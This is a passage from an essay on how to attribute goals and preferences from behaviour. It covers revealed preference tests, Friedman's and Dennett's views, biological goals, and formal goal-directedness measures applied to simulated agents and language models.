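More choices increase the power of the test. If the shopper faces each of the two budgets five times, choosing afresh each time, a violation occurs if at least one choice from each set of five falls in the critical third. The probability of that is (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75%. But more choices don't help if the budget lines never cross. Suppose prices stay the same and Anna has 8 to spend on the first trip and 16 on the second. If she spends it all, she couldn't have afforded her second basket on the first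 trip, so her choices can't conflict. Records of household spending can have this weakness when incomes rise a lot and relative prices change little.

The test's power also depends on how the random chooser chooses. Suppose a shopper spends a random share of her budget on oranges, with every share between a quarter and three quarters equally likely. She has no ranking of baskets either, but her choice falls in each critical region only one time in six, so the test catches her only one time in 36. People who choose carelessly may still tend towards a mixture of goods, so a test that catches most people who choose uniformly over the whole budget may miss most careless choosers.

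Reinhard Selten combined a theory's success with the difficulty of the test in one number:

predictive success = share of subjects who pass − share of possible behaviour that would pass.

If 95 out of 100 shoppers pass the test with two trips, the measure is 0.95 − 0.89, or 0.06. If 80 out of 100 pass the test with ten trips, it is 0.80 − 0.25, or 0.55. The second result is much better evidence that the shoppers are maximising something, although fewer of them passed. The predictive success of the sceptic's unrestricted claim is 1 − 1, or zero, because everybody passes a test of that claim and so does all possible behaviour.

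### Choices as the only evidence

A GARP test uses only choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argued that economics as a whole needs no other evidence. They were responding to neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study economic decisions. They didn't object to economists taking ideas for their models from psychology. But they held that an economic model makes no claims about the brain, so no brain scan could refute it, and that it doesn't matter what produces people's choices as long as the choices fit the model.

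The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), thinks the best parts of their essay rest on a sensible observation. If two fields study different things, the results of one can't contradict those of the other, just as a study of cats couldn't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complains that they come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

Beck distinguishes two claims. The first is that choices are the only evidence about preferences, and the second is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. The second would support the first, because there would be nothing beyond choices to find evidence about. Dietrich and List reject both claims and treat Gul and Pesendorfer's position as a radical form of behaviourism.

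In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the second claim without relying on a general behaviourism about the mind. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about how any of this works. Researchers have also applied the theory of choice to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are patterns in choice rather than mental states, the theory applies to all of these agents as long as they choose consistently, not only to those with the right mental states.

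Thoma adds that the preferences in economic models are much more detailed than the desires people ordinarily have. Her example is an agent who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist needs options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". On the first day the agent probably just wanted coffee, and it is hard to believe that she compared options like that before having it.

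Beck replies that the mental state could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, rather than a conscious comparison, even if she is aware of only part of that mechanism. He also considers an observer who sees her only on ordinary days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit every choice on record. It would summarise those choices adequately but would be wrong about how she decides, because it leaves out her sensitivity to meetings.

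Critics also object that a pattern in someone's choices can't explain those choices. If "Anna prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea, her preference can't be the reason she chooses it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that the objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. She favours the view that we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns. A single ranking that fits a hundred of Anna's purchases would then help explain them, even though it identifies no cause.

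In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Burkhard Schipper argues that economists don't and couldn't rely on choices alone, because standard economic theory has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal.

### The objection from belief

The main objection to revealed preference theory is that choices reveal an agent's preferences only to someone who already knows what the agent believes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who finds Juliet in the tomb, thinks she is dead, and kills himself. Juliet is only asleep, so Romeo could have waited for her to wake up and then lived with her. If we infer his preferences from his choice and the options he really had, we wrongly conclude that he preferred death to a life with Juliet.

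In Beck's example, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he has mistaken it for avocado cream. An observer who attributes to him a preference for wasabi will probably be wrong about what he does the next time somebody offers him some. If he then refuses it because he has learned what it is, he will appear in a GARP test to have reversed his preference, though only his belief has changed.

A defender of the theory can treat belief as one of the circumstances of a choice. Preferring avocado cream would then mean choosing it in circumstances that include knowing which bowl it is in. Beck reports the philosopher Francesco Guala's objection that this brings back the psychological concepts that revealed preference theorists set out to eliminate.

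Thoma (2020) accepts part of that objection in *In defence of revealed preference theory*. She argues that the theory needs only a "limited mentalism", confined to the way we describe the agent's options. As Beck sets out her proposal, it has two conditions:

1. The description of the options must agree with what the agent believes about them, provided that those beliefs are consistent with each other.
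2. The description must include any feature that the agent perceives and that affects what she chooses.

Under the first condition, Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet, so his choice reveals a preference for dying over living without her. The same condition implies that Sam chose to eat avocado cream. Under the second condition, "the last apple" is a separate option for the party guest who leaves it on the tray. Neither condition requires the observer to know why the agent cares about a feature. Thoma can therefore still hold that a preference is a pattern in choice, provided the choices are between options as the agent sees them.

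Beck doubts that the second condition avoids relying on motives. The obvious reason for the observer to include the fact that an apple is the last one, but leave out the colour of the tray, is that the guest's preferences depend on the first and not the second. Other philosophers already propose describing options by the features that an agent's preferences depend on, and Beck argues that Thoma's condition requires the same information.

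This objection is weaker if we consider how an observer would find the information. A host can vary the colour of the tray and the number of apples on it, and see which changes affect what the guest takes. He doesn't need a theory of her motives to do that, even if her motives explain the result.

The first condition is a bigger problem for the theory. Nothing in Romeo's choice shows that he thinks Juliet is dead. We know it because he says so and because the letter explaining her plan never reached him. Speech and missing letters are not choice data in Gul and Pesendorfer's sense. Thoma's defence may save the claim that preferences are patterns in choice, but it requires giving up the claim that choices are all the evidence we need.

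Another way to deal with beliefs is to test them together with preferences. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the condition for this in 2015, and Andrews includes it among the checks for language models. An agent buys tickets that pay out in different circumstances, and the test is whether some fixed probabilities and some concave utility function for money would together make all her purchases optimal. The observer doesn't have to know the probabilities beforehand.

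Suppose Anna can buy tickets that pay 1 if it rains on Saturday and tickets that pay 1 if it stays dry. She makes two purchases.

| Purchase | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Money to spend | Anna buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 rain, 2 dry |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 16 | 4 rain, 6 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second set of tickets would have cost 14 at the first prices, when Anna had only 8. But they don't fit any fixed belief about the weather if her utility function is concave, meaning that an extra unit of money is worth no more to her when she already has more. On the first occasion she bought more rain tickets than dry ones at twice the price, which makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. On the second she bought more dry tickets at twice the price, so she must think dry weather is at least twice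 as likely as rain.

The observer has refuted a claim about Anna's beliefs and preferences together without assuming what either is. But she may have seen a new forecast between the two purchases, which the prices and quantities alone would not show. Even if her purchases were consistent, the observer could not use them to separate her beliefs from her preferences. Anna might buy extra rain tickets because she expects rain, or because she runs a market stall and needs the money more on a wet Saturday.

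## The view that a goal is justified by what it predicts

Instrumentalists, who judge a goal attribution by what it predicts, need not separate Anna's beliefs from her preferences. If two combinations of belief and preference predict equally well, we can use either. If neither predicts better than a description that mentions no goals, we have no reason to attribute a goal to her.

### Friedman's billiard player and his leaves

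The economist Milton Friedman defended this approach in his essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He wanted economists to judge a theory by the "precision, scope, and conformity with experience" of its predictions (quoted in Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman’s Methodology Essay*, 2020). He didn't think a theory's assumptions had to be realistic.

Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. He thought we could predict the expert's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly by eye and calculates instantly. No player does this. In the passage that Evonomics reprints, Friedman says he trusts the hypothesis because a player who couldn't somehow get much the same results would not be an expert. Similarly, he argued that firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to go out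 of business, so the survivors behave roughly as if they were maximising it, even if their managers rely on habit.

Taken literally, the billiard hypothesis makes some false predictions too, because experts miss. Suppose a player pots nine out of ten easy balls and half of the difficult ones. The hypothesis that he plays as if he had done the calculations implies that he pots them all. It may still be good enough for guessing which ball he will aim at, but not for setting betting odds on whether he will pot it.

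A critic writing for Mises Wire objects that Friedman couldn't say how accurate a theory's predictions need to be. Friedman's answer was that it depends on the purpose and on how well the available alternatives do. The critic also brings up phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The critic complains that, on Friedman's view, the only thing wrong with the phlogiston theory is that it predicted badly, and it doesn't matter that nobody has ever found any phlogiston.

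Friedman's example of the leaves on a tree compares two hypotheses. The first is that the leaves are arranged as if each one wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew where to find it and could move at once to any free position. It follows that in the northern hemisphere leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shades that side. Leaves don't want anything, but Friedman didn't count that against the hypothesis. He still preferred the second hypothesis, that sunlight helps leaves to grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that covers many other facts.

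The two explanations also make different predictions if somebody builds a fence that shades the south side. Leaves that could move at once would be on the other side by evening, whereas growth would take at least a season to change the pattern. A defender of the as-if hypothesis can restrict it to trees whose surroundings have not changed for years, but must then include that restriction in the claim.

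### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett offered a procedure for making predictions like these about any system. In *True Believers*, he describes it in four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

He calls this the intentional stance. When we take the physical stance, we instead predict a system's behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. When we take the design stance, we predict that a system will do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

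Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. The Martian and a human both watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. To reach the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate the movements of an enormous number of particles, and it can't understand how the human made it with so little information.

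People often call Dennett an instrumentalist. He accepted the word for a time but later resisted it, and in *Real Patterns* (1991) he described his position as a mild form of realism. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The centre of gravity of a ring lies in the hole, where there is no material, yet statements about it are true or false, and knowing where it is helps us predict when the ring will tip over.

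In the same paper, he proposed that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. Suppose we want to record which way a mouse turned at each of 100 forks. Writing "left" or "right" for each fork takes 100 bits. If we know where the cheese was and the mouse turned towards it 90 times, we can instead write "towards the cheese, except at these ten forks". There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten forks out of 100, so it takes 44 bits to specify which ten, and another seven to state how many exceptions there are. The total is 51 bits, about half the length of the list. If the mouse had turned towards the cheese only 50 times, the same method would take 103 bits, which is longer than the list.

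On this account, a goal can be a real pattern even if the system often makes mistakes. But the same data can contain more than one pattern. If the cheese was usually on the darker side of the fork, the rule "towards the dark" might have only 12 exceptions. Dennett accepted that two attributions could both be good, and could even lead to different predictions, without any deeper fact about which was right. An experimenter can often distinguish between them, though, here by putting the cheese on the brighter side.

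### Goals in biology

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, considers whether attributing goals to organisms states objective facts, projects human psychology onto nature or serves as a useful fiction. He discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. The two goals predict much the same movements in an ordinary lake, but different movements under an artificial light, which changes the light without changing the predators.

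The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to identify goal-directed processes by their behaviour alone. He looked for systems that reach the same endpoint by different routes and from different starting points, and correct for disturbances on the way. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl does this too, so Nagel had to add a condition to exclude it. Okasha doubts that any definition of this kind works, because none both excludes the marble and identifies a single goal, and they have trouble with a salmon swimming towards a native stream that has dried up. He concludes that a system's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined.

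An instrumentalist can treat the marble the same way as the falling stone. Physics predicts the marble's whole path, including how it rolls back and forth before it settles, so the goal of reaching the bottom adds nothing to the prediction. This argument requires comparing the physical description with the goal-based one, which Nagel's definition did not involve.

The comparison can also count against a goal that looks convincing. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take long detours to reach them, even when this means losing sight of the prey. Experiments have shown that a spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view, although it seems to study the scene first and plan a route. Okasha thinks that explaining the detour by the spider's beliefs and desires would hinder our understanding of it. An instrumentalist would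 judge the rule by whether it predicts better than the goal does. It should wherever the horizontal lines lead away from the prey, since a spider that had planned its route would ignore them.

Evolutionary biologists also attribute goals to whole organisms when they explain why a behaviour evolved. They may say that worker honeybees eat each other's eggs because they want the colony to raise the queen's offspring instead. Nobody thinks that a bee has this desire. Okasha defends the practice because it captures a "real pattern in nature": most of an organism's traits contribute to one end, its evolutionary fitness.

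He also describes cases where that pattern fails. An ant infected with a parasitic liver fluke climbs to the tip of a blade of grass every evening and clamps on. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. If we attribute to the ant the single goal of surviving and reproducing, we will predict its foraging correctly but not its evening climb. We would predict the climb much better by assuming that the ant acts to increase the fluke's fitness.

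### What a chatbot wants

Interpretationism, a related view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider what this implies for language models. They start from the idea that a language model is like a photocopier, and that its text gets its meaning from what people have written. This is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model uses a new name for a new thing, because there is no earlier use to copy. If the model has intentions, it can introduce a name as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require them to be conscious.

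Frankish (2024) notes in *What are large language models doing* that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. An interpretationist who wonders whether a chatbot has its own reasons can compare the predictions that follow from attributing different desires to it. "It wants to produce a probable next word" is compatible with almost any reply, and helps a user predict the reply only if she already knows which words are probable. "It wants to answer my question" implies that a question about trains will get a reply about trains, and that the reply will change if she corrects a mistake in the question. The second attribution can also turn out to be wrong, for example if the chatbot has instructions to talk only about a company's products.

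In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, so they do not treat behaviour alone as enough.

### Comparing agents with devices

To choose between a goal and a mechanical rule, we need a way of scoring their predictions. In the comparison of "agents" with "devices" by Orseau and colleagues, each side is a large family of descriptions. Let G be the probability that the agent family assigns to the path a system actually took, and D the probability that the device family assigns to it. If the odds are even at the start, Bayes' rule gives

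P(agent | path) = G ÷ (G + D).

G and D are each an average over all the members of a family, weighted by how plausible each member was beforehand, so an observer cannot choose a goal after the fact and give it full credit for fitting. If four goals have equal weight, one that fits perfectly contributes only a quarter of its own probability to G.

The agents in this family usually take one of the best actions for their goal, but sometimes make mistakes. The observer doesn't know how often, so the calculation averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. If K out of T steps were among the best available for a goal, that goal gives the path a probability of

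1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, K) × (one factor for each step),

where C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K steps out of T. The factor for a good step is 1 divided by the number of equally good actions, and the factor for a mistake is 1 divided by the number of other actions. For the mouse with 90 good turns out of 100, every factor is 1, and the formula gives 1/101 × 1/C(100, 90). That is a probability of about 1 in 2⁵¹, which corresponds to the 51 bits of the shorter description.

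A device reacts to its immediate context. In the experiments, the context is what the system has in front of it together with its last move. If there are four possible moves, and the system has been in a context n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times there, that context contributes

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! ÷ (n + 3)!

to D, and the contributions of all the contexts are multiplied together. On the first visit to a context, every move has a probability of 1/4. If the system moves left, the probability that it will do so again on the next visit is 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. The device family has to learn what the system does in each context separately, whereas an agent with a known goal has only one thing for the observer to learn, its error rate.

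Suppose a system takes ten steps, and each is the only best move for the same one of four goals. That goal gives the path a probability of 1/11, which we multiply by the goal's weight of 1/4 to get 1/44. We can ignore the other three goals because they could only add to this. If all ten steps are the same move in the same context, as in a walk down a straight corridor, D is 3! × 10!/13!, or 6/1716. The probability that the system is an agent is then about 0.87. The table compares this case with three others, in which the system passes through five contexts twice each.

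| The ten steps | G | D | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context, always the only best move | 1/44 | 6/1,716 | 0.87 |
| Five contexts, always the only best move, and the same move on both visits | 1/44 | 1/100,000 | 0.9996 |
| The same, but with one mistake | 1/1,320 | 1/200,000 | 0.993 |
| Five contexts, the same move on both visits, but two equally good moves at every step | 1/45,056 | 1/100,000 | 0.69 |

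Here, a single mistake weakens the evidence for a goal only slightly. The evidence is much weaker if the system has two equally good moves at every step, because the goal then leaves half of the system's choices unexplained. A walk across open ground, where many routes are equally short, is therefore weaker evidence of a goal than a walk of the same length through a maze.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a small simulated grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four candidate goals was to reach a different balloon. They moved the system along various paths and calculated each path's probability under each of the two families. The figures below are negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction.

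| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing to another balloon on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

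The direct path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, even though the system took almost twice as many steps as it needed. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching that balloon compensated for the wasted steps.

For the path with a change of direction, the analysis allowed the agent to switch goals, with a probability that fell as the walk went on. Without this allowance, the agent's figure was 92.1, and the path would have counted as evidence for a device. So whether the system looked like an agent depended on whether the observer had considered agents that switch goals.

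The method gave the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device, but neither family predicted the path well. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, which is better than both. The method assumes that every system belongs to one family or the other, so a high probability for "device" can mean only that the agent family predicted the system even less well.

The wall-following path also shows that the result depends heavily on which goals are listed. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, although one might say that the system wants to do this. Orseau and colleagues think we are no longer tempted to say so once we notice that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the behaviour. An observer could test that opinion by adding wall-avoidance to the list.

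Making the lists as long as possible creates a different problem. Orseau and colleagues consider a device family that includes every computer program, with a program's weight halved for each extra bit of its length. Some of those programs work out the best action for a goal and take it, so they behave exactly like agents. If the part of the program that does this takes 50 bits, the agent family can be at most about 2⁵⁰ times as probable as the device family, however long we watch. As a partial remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

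### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with pure chance rather than with a family of devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on Dennett's view. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to be explained and a utility function over some outcome, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. For every level of expected utility that a system could achieve, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects.
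3. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Score how much better its predictions are than a uniformly random guess.

Including every level of success means that the system doesn't have to be a good maximiser to count as goal-directed. Making each policy as random as possible avoids building in assumptions about how the system achieves its success. In symbols, the score for a policy π and a utility function U is

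MEG(π, U) = max over β of the expected value of Σ [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/number of actions)],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and the expected value is for a system that follows π. For a single decision, the predicted policy π_β is the exponential rule already used for Anna's coffee, with β in place of α. For a series of decisions, the rule also takes later decisions into account.

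Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction is a policy that also goes to the cheese 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of ln 2. The average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the mouse's choice is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

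For a random guess it is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A nat is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If we start with even odds between the goal-directed policy and a random chooser, about 24 turns by the 80% mouse will typically bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the goal-directed policy. The perfect mouse needs seven turns.

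A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a small change to the measure would give this mouse −0.69. The score would then be negative for any system that does worse than chance, so it would distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it.

They prove several properties of the measure:

- **The units of utility don't matter.** If we used the same rule with β fixed at 1, we would predict that the mouse goes to the cheese 88% of the time, but doubling the utilities would raise this to 98%. A perfect mouse would then seem more goal-directed merely because we had changed the scale. Choosing the best β removes this effect.
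- **The score has limits.** It is zero for a uniformly random policy and can't exceed the sum of the logarithms of the number of actions at each decision. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only best one, or the only worst one. Longer tasks can therefore produce higher scores.
- **A system that can't influence an outcome scores zero for it.** All its policies achieve the same expected utility, so the most random one is a uniform guess.
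- **An intermediate step can score at least as high as the final goal.** Suppose a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by affecting where it ends up. Its score for where it ends up must then be at least as high as its score for eating.

Because of the last property, an observer doesn't always have to wait for the final outcome, but also can't tell from a high score what the system ultimately wants.

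If we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score over a class of functions. When the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese and being indifferent. For larger classes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions.

### The cliff experiments

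The measure was tested in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff that runs between them. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further towards the cliff. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for every other square.

In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used policies that made mistakes at different rates. When the error rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the score for the true reward function fell from 2.4 to 0.20. The highest score that the neural network found for any utility function fell from 26.1 to 2.9. At an error rate of 0.9, both scores were close to zero.

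The difference between 2.4 and 26.1 is striking because the policy with an error rate of 0.1 was trying to maximise the true reward. This is probably because it made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas the measure's exponential rule implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. To match the policy's poor results, the predicted policy has to be much more random overall, which makes it predict the good moves badly.

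In the second experiment, they used optimal policies but made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to as many as four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal mostly lowered the score for the true reward. Many policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The scores in the second column stayed high because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does.

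With one goal square, the search over utility functions found a lower score than the true reward's, although the true reward is also a function of the squares. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may miss the best function, so the score it finds is only a lower bound.

They also acknowledge that calculating the score requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The calculation may be impractical for large problems. The score also depends on which situations the system happens to encounter, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if an early choice leads to different situations.

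The score depends most on the choice of outcome. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as one would expect from the theorem that every system has some goal reading. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues don't think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be informative. A system may also score close to zero because nobody thought to include the outcome it is pursuing. They therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

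### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no behavioural measure can be objective, and most of their examples target this measure. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, and even a random walk counts as optimal. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because under it any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

But the definition gives this mouse a score of zero, however it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in this maze, so all mice are equally goal-directed towards the cheese there. A measure that divided each score by the highest possible one would have a serious problem here, because it would have to divide zero by zero. The formula that Everitt and colleagues used for language models has this problem when the best possible score is no better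 than a random one. A score in nats does not, because zero means that the mouse's movements provide no evidence for the goal. The experimenter can get evidence by putting cheese in the maze.

In a variant, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise "affecting" the outcome. If the outcome is falling into the hole, the score is zero, since both directions have the same expected utility. The score can be higher only if we choose a different outcome, such as which side the mouse falls in from.

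The objection about how specific a goal is is stronger. Suppose there are three doors, with cheese behind the left and middle ones, and a mouse always chooses the left. The goal of getting any cheese scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/3), or 0.41, because its best prediction divides the probability equally between the two doors with cheese. The narrower goal of getting the cheese on the left scores much higher, at ln 3, or 1.10. Yet a mouse that would eat any cheese, and went left because that piece was nearer, would behave in the same way.

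The cliff experiment has the same problem. The agent's reward function gave equal value to all four goal squares, but the narrower goal scored about twice as high. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the highest score would have been wrong about the reward it was optimising. In the door example, removing the cheese on the left would help, because a mouse that wanted any cheese should then choose the middle door. But each of Rajcic and Søgaard's further distinctions, such as eating the cheese now or later, needs its own experiment.

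Rajcic and Søgaard also object that MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't handle several agents. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each decides where to move while observing the other's decision. The measure requires a causal diagram without loops, but here each decision influences the other. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss methods from game theory that could handle this, but point out that the calculations grow exponentially. One mouse may also walk away from the cheese as a bluff. To respond well, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

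The loop disappears if we record the mice step by step, so that each responds to the other's previous move. We can then treat one mouse as part of the other's environment. Suppose there is cheese at both ends of a corridor, and mouse B always gets to the left-hand piece first. Mouse A gets cheese only if it goes right, and it always does. With B's behaviour held fixed, A scores 0.69 for getting cheese, even if it walks past the nearer piece. The definition therefore still applies when there is a second agent whose behaviour we already know. It can't be used to predict what A will do once B starts responding to A's choices, because that would require a model of how each mouse reasons about the other.

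Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score of this kind describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues could agree with much of this, since their score also depends on a choice of variables. But two observers who choose the same decisions, outcome and environment will calculate the same score for a given utility function, and either may find that the goal they expected predicts no better than chance.

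## The view that a goal is a state inside the agent

Mentalists think that a goal attribution can be wrong even if it predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly. When they say that Anna wants coffee, they mean that she is in a state that helps cause her to walk to the café. They can agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that a goal-directedness score only describes how well a model fits, and still hold that there is a further fact about what the system wants.

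### Dietrich and List's argument

Dietrich and List base their case on how other sciences treat things that nobody can observe directly. Physicists see the trail that an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, and they accept that electrons exist because their best theory could not be true otherwise. Dietrich and List call the things that a theory needs in this way its ontological commitments. Their argument has three premises:

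1. Our best economic theories of decision-making are committed to something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat the commitments of our best theories as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

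A behaviourist can reply that a preference ranking is only a convenient summary of choices. Dietrich and List object that this means accepting some of a theory's commitments and dismissing others at will. The standard theory of particle physics required the Higgs boson to exist before anyone had detected it, and a physicist who accepted the theory had reason to believe the boson existed. Behaviourists could instead say that they doubt the economic theories themselves, but Dietrich and List suspect few economists would want to defend behaviourism that way.

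The behaviourist could also grant that something real corresponds to the ranking but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List answer that beliefs represent the world from the agent's point of view and preferences motivate her actions, so if something in Anna does these jobs, that is a good indication that it is a mental state. They do not need the stronger claim that doing the job is all there is to being a mental state, and they set consciousness aside.

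None of this requires evidence other than choices. An economist who looks only at choices can still have a theory about the mental states behind them, just as archaeologists who dig up pots and pans have theories about how people lived.

The argument depends on the condition in the second premise. Friedman's hypothesis about leaves posits that leaves want sunlight, yet nobody concludes that they do, because a better theory explains the same facts without the desire. Someone who expects psychologists to explain Anna's shopping by habit and impulse can reject her preferences on the same grounds. Dietrich and List themselves deny that the best theory of behaviour has to involve maximisation. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people have preferences of some kind, not whether Anna prefers coffee to tea.

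### Same behaviour, different insides

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known argument that we cannot tell from behaviour what is going on inside a system, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Their machine looks up what the user has typed so far and returns the next line of a stored conversation. It would pass any one-hour conversational test, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

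We can build a small version of Block's machine for the mouse in the maze. Suppose there are ten forks, and at each one the smell of cheese comes from the left or the right. A table that lists a turn for every possible sequence of smells needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 entries, or 2,046. If we fill it in with the turns a cheese-seeking mouse would make, a toy that follows the table will behave exactly like the mouse in every maze of this kind. The toy and the mouse will get the same score on any behavioural measure, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, but a mentalist can still say that only the mouse wants cheese.

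An instrumentalist may answer that such tables are impossible for anything interesting. If a user could choose between just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore work in some other way. But Block needed only the possibility of intelligent behaviour without intelligence to show that the two are different. He did not claim that anyone could build his machine.

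The toy and the mouse also respond differently to interference. If we change one entry in the toy's table, it will go wrong only after one particular sequence of smells. If we suppress the mouse's appetite, it may ignore the smell at every fork. So the mentalist's claim can be tested, but only by changing something inside the system.

Lyle Zynda made a related point about beliefs in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000). Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, with probabilities as her degrees of belief. Zynda showed that a different description fits the same preferences equally well. It replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10, and has the agent add up b × u − u over the possible outcomes instead of p × u, where u is the utility of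 each outcome.

Suppose again that Anna is 90% sure the café is open, and that she values coffee at 10, walking on at 4, and finding the door locked at 0.

| | Usual description | Zynda's description |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the café is open | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Belief that it is shut | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Value of trying the door | 9 | 81 |
| Value of walking on | 4 | 36 |

The values in the last column are always nine times the usual ones, so both descriptions predict the same choices for Anna. But the beliefs in Zynda's description don't behave like probabilities, because Anna's beliefs that the café is open and that it is shut add up to 11, while certainty is 10. Her choices alone therefore can't show that the degrees of belief in her head obey the laws of probability.

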